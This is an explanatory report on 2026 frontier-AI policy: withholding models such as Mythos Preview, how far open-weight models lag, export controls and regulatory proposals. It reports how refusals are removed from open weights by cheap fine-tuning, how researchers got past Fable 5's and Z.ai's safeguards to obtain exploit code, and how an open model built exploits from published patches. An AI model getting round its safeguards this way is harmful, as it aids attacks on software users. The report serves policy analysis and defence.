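A stronger model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. If it misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every measure it had, meaning that the model's behaviour matched people's intentions more closely than any predecessor's. But the company rated the risk from the model acting against those intentions as higher than before, though still very low.

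Someone could also steal an unreleased model. Withholding the weights doesn't stop people who ignore the restriction, such as foreign intelligence services. Even Anthropic, which takes the problem seriously, found 18,000 flaws to repair in its own systems. It said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

The other objection to keeping models in-house is more about power than accidents, because only the developer gets the full benefit of a model that nobody else can fully use. Anthropic reported that its protein specialists had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Most outside biologists who put similar questions to Fable 5 would have received answers from an older model. The restriction has a sound safety reason, but it also gave Anthropic's scientists a large advantage over their peers.

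The advantage matters most in AI research, where being ahead can help a company get further ahead. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on a set of capability tests about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR thought that help from AI could account for much of the acceleration, but CAND notes that METR attached considerable uncertainty to the estimate. Some of the help presumably came from models that customers could use too, so withholding models can't explain all of the acceleration.

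A developer can reasonably defend the first weeks of internal use as testing, since it would be worse to give the public a system nobody had used. This defense is less convincing when a company relies on an unreleased model for months, because by then the model is doing productive work and not just undergoing tests. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on AI capabilities, and once it ends, the company may use a model for that research however long the public has to wait. Amodei has proposed that the law require risk assessments for models used internally as well as for those on sale. METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic gave it access.

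## How much time does withholding buy?

Keeping a model from the public works only until someone else releases one as good. For the generators that companies withheld between 2019 and 2022, that took two to 18 months. Researchers now measure this delay directly. They pay most attention to open-weight models, because developers can't take back weights they have published.

### Why published weights stay public

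According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the control it would have over a hosted model. Deleting the original upload does not remove the copies on other people's computers.

The safeguards inside the file don't last either. Developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, usually near the end of its training. This changes how the model answers but removes little of what it learned earlier, so anyone with the weights can undo it with a little more training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, review several experiments that did this. One team removed the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chatbot for under $200 in computing. Another needed only about 100 examples. A third found that even harmless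 training data weakened the refusals, so people may damage safeguards without meaning to. Toh and Jain concluded that tests of the original model reveal little about its altered copies.

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading. Within days, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had published a recipe for turning that version into a passable chatbot for under $600. The researchers soon took down their demonstration because it made false statements and cost too much to run, but anyone with the leaked weights could still follow the recipe. No disaster followed, but LLaMA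 was weaker than the best chatbots people could already use online. In July, Meta let almost anyone download its successor, Llama 2.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines the results of many standard tests into one score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better.

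That rule favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher lengthens the gap to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So four months is probably a low estimate.

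Epoch AI gave two more reasons why the true gap may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. And unreleased closed models have no public scores, so they can't widen the measured gap.

AISI measured hacking ability separately, and in July 2026 it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. In 2025 AISI had found gaps of six to ten months, so open models seemed to be catching up.

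AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it rested on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its figures did not predict how quickly open models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview had just made. Epoch AI estimated that this jump put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

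Other estimates of the hacking gap are similar. Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a person, put the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lee and Barry (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to hacking tests alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table also includes two figures from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings.

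| Source | Date | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
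| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Lee and Barry rated GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, highest among open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short wait with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting restrictions on their most capable hacking models.

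Sources disagree on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which benefits if people see open rivals as dangerous. Lee and Barry's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both accounts could be right if GLM-5.3 can build the same kinds of attack as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

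Price matters as well as ability. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article relaying a WIRED report, describes a test in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. An attacker could therefore make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's, and may need only one to succeed.

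### Working out the delay

Suppose that a developer holds a model back for a time H. A rival may release an equivalent after a time R, and open-weight models may catch up after a lag L. The public gets the ability at whichever point comes first, so

delay = the smallest of H, R and L

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, so H was 63 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. If completing that attack made it equivalent to Mythos Preview, R was 16 days, and the last 47 days of Anthropic's hold added no further delay.

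Other tests suggest that GPT-5.5 was not equivalent to Mythos Preview. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. According to a social-media post quoted by Mediafax, it also scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5. By that measure GPT-5.5 was not equivalent, and the delay could have been the full 63 days.

Neither figure shows how long criminals had to wait, because OpenAI and Anthropic put safeguards on their public models. Unless someone steals the weights or gets past the filters, the wait for access without safeguards depends mainly on L.

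| What the public gets | When | Delay from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A guarded model that can complete the same simulated attack | 23 April (GPT-5.5) | 16 days |
| A guarded model at least as strong overall | 9 June (Fable 5) | 63 days |
| Similar hacking ability with weak safeguards | About 28 August (GLM-5.3, if it is close enough) | About 143 days |

The third row assumes that Z.ai published the weights at the end of its two weeks. Z.ai's safeguards were weak, by Anthropic's account. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude's safeguards.

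Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview does not account for all 143 days. If Anthropic had released the model in April with filters that worked, criminals would still have had to wait for an open model. Withholding helped to the extent that the filters would have failed. In May, Anthropic said no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model, so withholding the model probably prevented some use without effective safeguards.

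Withholding can also make L longer, because developers of open models can distil a closed model, training their own on its answers, only if they can get those answers. Suppose an open developer would need seven months to match a model unaided and five months with its answers. Withholding the model then delays unguarded access by two months, even if the filters on a public version would have been perfect.

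The evidence for this effect is thin. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in building exploits, and its headline suggested that distillation might be the reason. But open developers can also improve their models in other ways. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, which doesn't require another model's answers.

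By June 2026, some observers thought the hold was already pointless, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The week Uren wrote, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to CyberScoop. Such a short timeline is a reason to expect little from a permanent restriction, but a few months can still be useful if people repair their software in that time.

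### The argument over open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. It proposes six steps. An analyst identifies a particular threat, establishes how serious it is without open models, assesses how well existing defences cope, looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain.

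Most studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps. When they applied the method, they found that open models that search for software flaws added little risk at that time, because other tools already did this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce and which victims can do little to prevent.

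How much GLM-5.3 adds depends on which existing tools it is compared with. It may add nothing to what Mythos Preview can do. But criminals could not use Mythos Preview, so for them the fair comparison is with guarded models and weaker open ones, and GLM-5.3 adds a good deal to those. Kapoor and colleagues' finding about software flaws was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it can't settle the question for those of late 2026.

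In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued against open release of the most capable models, at least until developers knew more about the risks. Openness makes ordinary software safer because many people can find and fix faults. But fixing an open model does not stop people from using the old copy, and the defence may have to come from elsewhere, such as a hospital's computer department. Seger and colleagues thought developers could secure many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release and special access for researchers. Toh and Jain note that a 2024 US government report found the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but concluded that officials should develop the ability to monitor them and act later.

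The case for open weights begins with competition and independence. Anyone can offer an open model as a service, so prices stay low and a few companies can't decide who benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone. Users can adapt their copy to a language that large companies neglect, and nobody else can change or withdraw it. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, people relying on a downloaded model could keep using it. Some research, including some of AISI's safety work, requires access to the weights.

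Open models can help with defence too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

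The disagreement could be tested once GLM-5.3 was public. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. A rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by his view but no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive repairs ahead.

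Neither month is strong evidence. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and many of October's announcements may have come from defenders who found flaws before anyone exploited them. Even if the autumn had been calm, that would not have shown that an open release in April would have been safe, because defenders had months to prepare in between.

### Testing and filtering before open release

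Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, it tried to measure how dangerous someone could make them. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, pointing out that published weights can't be recalled. OpenAI's researchers assumed that users would remove the models' refusals, so they did the same to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. They also trained it to hack using "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

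The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It did slightly better than other open models on some biology tasks, but did not go far beyond what they could already do. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025.

This test is better than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because it measures what a determined user could get out of the weights. But its results depend on the testers' skill. Someone may find a better training method in 2027, and the 2025 weights will still be available to try it on. If a model fails the test, the result helps the developer only if they can then make the model safer in a way that lasts.

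Filtering training data might buy time. If a developer removes dangerous material before training begins, the model never learns it, and a user who wants the model to know it has to teach it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about that subject than unfiltered ones but did about as well on others. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than refusal training usually withstands. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

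But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a stronger model might work out some of what it had not read. Filtering will probably work much less well for hacking than for biology. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change software, so a developer could hardly filter out that skill and still have a good programming model. The developer could at least leave out the special hacking practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

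### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, 45 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the roughly 50 organisations with access had found more than 10,000 flaws in their software that they rated high or critical in severity. Companies that maintain their own code could repair it quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

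Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, were slower to fix flaws. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them and got 6,202 possible flaws that the model rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated, but far fewer had been fixed.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
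|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Confirmed and waiting for Anthropic to report them | 827 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Counting less serious flaws as well, they had repaired 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, or 6%. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted these figures from Anthropic for the same day.

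Anthropic expected many more repairs soon and thought it had missed some that maintainers hadn't announced. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Even for a flaw reported on 7 April, they would have had until 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5 came out. The 63-day hold was too short for the ordinary repair process, so most of the benefit to open-source software depended on the filters and on how long open models took to catch up.

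Mediafax quotes a post about a study of how much faster firms found flaws with access to Mythos Preview. The study compared 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The American firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. When the study used 26 large firms outside China as the comparison instead, the gain was about 40%. The smaller figure is probably fairer because large firms resemble each other more, but Anthropic chose the participants, and they may have been improving faster anyway. The study also did not measure how many of the disclosed flaws were repaired.

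A repair also protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such changes and had it work out which flaws they repaired. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. One let a malicious website take files from visitors' computers. As Lambert pointed out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. But the time between writing a repair and delivering it now matters more, because an open model was able to use the repairs to build attacks.

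Seven months after the first restricted release, widely used software still had many undiscovered flaws. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had already searched with Mythos Preview, and had built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites CyberScoop's report that the software's owners had patched all these flaws, and TechCrunch's narrower report that OpenAI had prepared patches for the 948 potential Linux problems. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948.

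Restrictions can begin to hurt defenders once open models are good enough for attackers. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI's limits on its programme for defenders already put them at a disadvantage against people using open models without safeguards.

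## Who can order a company to hold back or withdraw a model?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to them. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night. The order relied on export-control law, which Congress did not write for chatbots. Several governments now have some power over the release of AI models, but they can act at different stages, and most can do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

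### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Amodei. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including the American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

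The government acted after learning of Amazon's report on Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He did not explain why that risk required these particular restrictions.

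An unnamed senior official gave another reason, complaining that the company had handled the concerns recklessly and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The directive may therefore have been partly a response to a refusal.

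Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no frontier developer could release anything new. It later reported that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order didn't affect.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and had much to gain from the result. The tests also measured only what Amazon's method had exposed so far, and officials on 12 June couldn't know whether a more determined attacker would expose more. The government had a better case for a brief suspension while it investigated than for one of nearly three weeks.

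A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government reversed its judgement within three days. Testing before release can't find every bypass, so a government that approves a model still needs some way to act later. But an approval gives a company little certainty if officials can reverse it without saying what standard the model failed to meet.

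Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, but Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

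Anthropic made several concessions. It trained the new classifier against Amazon's method, which caused more false alarms, and promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also reported that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5, but it makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown.

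### Is access to a chatbot an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under the department's export regulations, lets it tell a particular company that a licence is needed if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

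When a user in Paris sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, the weights stay on a server, so it is not obvious that anything is exported. Other experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The two sides settled the dispute through talks, which left the legal question open.

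Export law is even less useful against open weights, because it generally exempts information that anyone can freely obtain.

### What governments can do, and when

The table sorts the main measures by the moment at which they apply.

| Measure | When it applies | What the authority can do | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules (2023) | Before public launch | Refuse to let the service launch | No |
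| American executive order (June 2026) | Before release | Test models that companies submit | Only if the company agrees |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Before and after release | Nothing legally enforceable | Through the company's own controls |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | At release and after incidents | Enforce disclosure | California requires summaries of the risks |
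| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | At and after release | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mostly not |
| American export controls (as used in June 2026) | After release | Require a licence for foreign users | Only use by foreign employees |
| Data-protection orders (Italy, 2023) | After release | Stop a company from processing personal data | Only where the use involves such data |

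A check before release can prevent harm, but officials have to judge a model that few people have used. Powers that apply after release let them judge how people actually use it. An order after release can still stop further use of a hosted model, but only an order before publication can keep open weights from the public.

### American testing without a veto

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 letter, set up a voluntary system for companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. It also created a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software flaws. The order did not require companies to submit models for testing, and it did not let officials block a release.

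CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that helped to test Kimi K3, is responsible for most of the testing. On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce. The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. Under its 2025 mandate from the US Department of Commerce, it also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it has advocated for the companies as well as tested their models.

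In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with few or no safeguards. CAISI could report a dangerous result to the company and to other officials, but it couldn't stop the company from releasing the model.

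Government requests can influence a company even when they are voluntary. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. It had good reason to agree, having just seen Anthropic lose its best product. Such an arrangement may prevent harm, but outsiders can't tell what would have happened if the company had refused, and the company has no formal decision to appeal.

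CAISSI has also become less independent. In October, the White House planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two of Trump's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without published results, outsiders can't check whether officials restricted a model because of its test results.

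On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which added promises about internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It does let the public and the other signatories complain when a company breaks a promise that all six made.

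State laws are enforceable but require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban. Amodei groups Illinois' SB 315, which passed in 2026, with these transparency laws.

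A company in California could publish an honest report that its model was dangerous and release the model the same day without breaking SB 53. But the report would make it easier for a victim to show that the company had known of the danger.

### Europe, China and Italy

The European Commission has the clearest power to withdraw a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

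The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's permission to launch. The law is therefore more like food safety rules, which let inspectors recall a product, than medicine rules, which require the seller to get approval first.

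China requires approval before release. Since August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Officials also test the larger models before allowing them to launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, so requiring approval evidently didn't prevent an active industry from growing.

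The Chinese assessment mainly tests what a model says. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The forbidden content includes discrimination, false information and challenges to the state. A model could do well on these questions and still be excellent at breaking into computers. Z.ai was able to publish GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay that it had announced itself.

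Italy was the first Western country to force a major chatbot offline. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages, and had recently leaked some users' information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving people a way to object, and adding an age check.

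David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that when Italian programmers lost ChatGPT, their output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. A national order can therefore change a company's behaviour more easily than its users' behaviour. In 2025, the same authority moved against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's open weights.

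The Italian and American authorities each based their order on a law made for another purpose, and both orders ended within a month, after the company made changes. The Italian authority published the conditions OpenAI had to meet, while Anthropic had to find out in private talks what would satisfy the Commerce Department.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Most of these laws apply once a company offers a model to someone else. China's rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market. They generally don't cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless that use is essential to something it sells or affects people's rights.

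California goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state can penalise a company that fails to send them, but it can't order it to stop using a model.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. None of the measures in the table would have given an American regulator a clear power to stop that test beforehand, and the regulator would also have had to know about it. A public launch is easy to see, but a model that its developer uses internally may look from outside like any other program in a data centre.

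### Amodei's five principles

Just before the government blocked his company's models, Amodei had asked for a law giving it the power to block models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he wanted Congress to go beyond the executive order and make testing compulsory. The essay it described, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Government or licensed private testers would examine frontier models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism.

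On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles that go further. The first three would extend checks to the whole life of a model.

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models. Under a defined legal procedure, officials could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
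- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Amodei compared this to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the bank.

The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

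Such a wait matters most if AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. Suppose that the first model takes 120 days to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take

120 + 60 + 30 + … ≈ 240 days

With a 60-day wait between each, the same ten generations would take 240 + 9 × 60 = 780 days. If each generation took a year, the wait would add only about a sixth to the time. The example exaggerates the delay, because work with the previous model could continue. But it shows why Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction most when the reaction is running fast.

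Under the fifth principle, an agency would set thresholds for model ability and matching safety standards, and it could block the training or use of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the standard. Amodei prefers ability thresholds to a limit on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggested CAISSI as the agency but proposed no values for the thresholds.

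Under the second principle, officials have to find that a model's risk is unacceptable. Under the fifth, they can block a model that presents no immediate danger if the company has not shown that its safeguards match the model's abilities. When tests can no longer measure a model's limits, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, officials would find it harder to justify blocking the model under the second principle than under the fifth. The fifth is therefore the stronger protection, but it also gives officials more discretion.

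Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also argued that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the essay, agreed with him on both points. Without that liability, a company that had passed a required test would have little reason to look for dangers the test missed.

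### What Altman and Brockman proposed

Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for shared industry standards. One is that AI should be limited in how much more intelligent than people it may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The other is that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they thought the test should be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, since OpenAI has found this harder with more capable models.

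OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its perplexity is

1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

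Perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, partly because models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats each word as a single token and gives the right word a probability of ¼, while another splits each word into two tokens and gives each correct token a probability of ½. They predict words equally well, since ½ × ½ = ¼, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the problem of comparing laboratories, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies could correct for the difference in tokens by measuring prediction per character on the same text. But perplexity would still leave out much of what a model gains from using tools or reasoning for longer before it answers.

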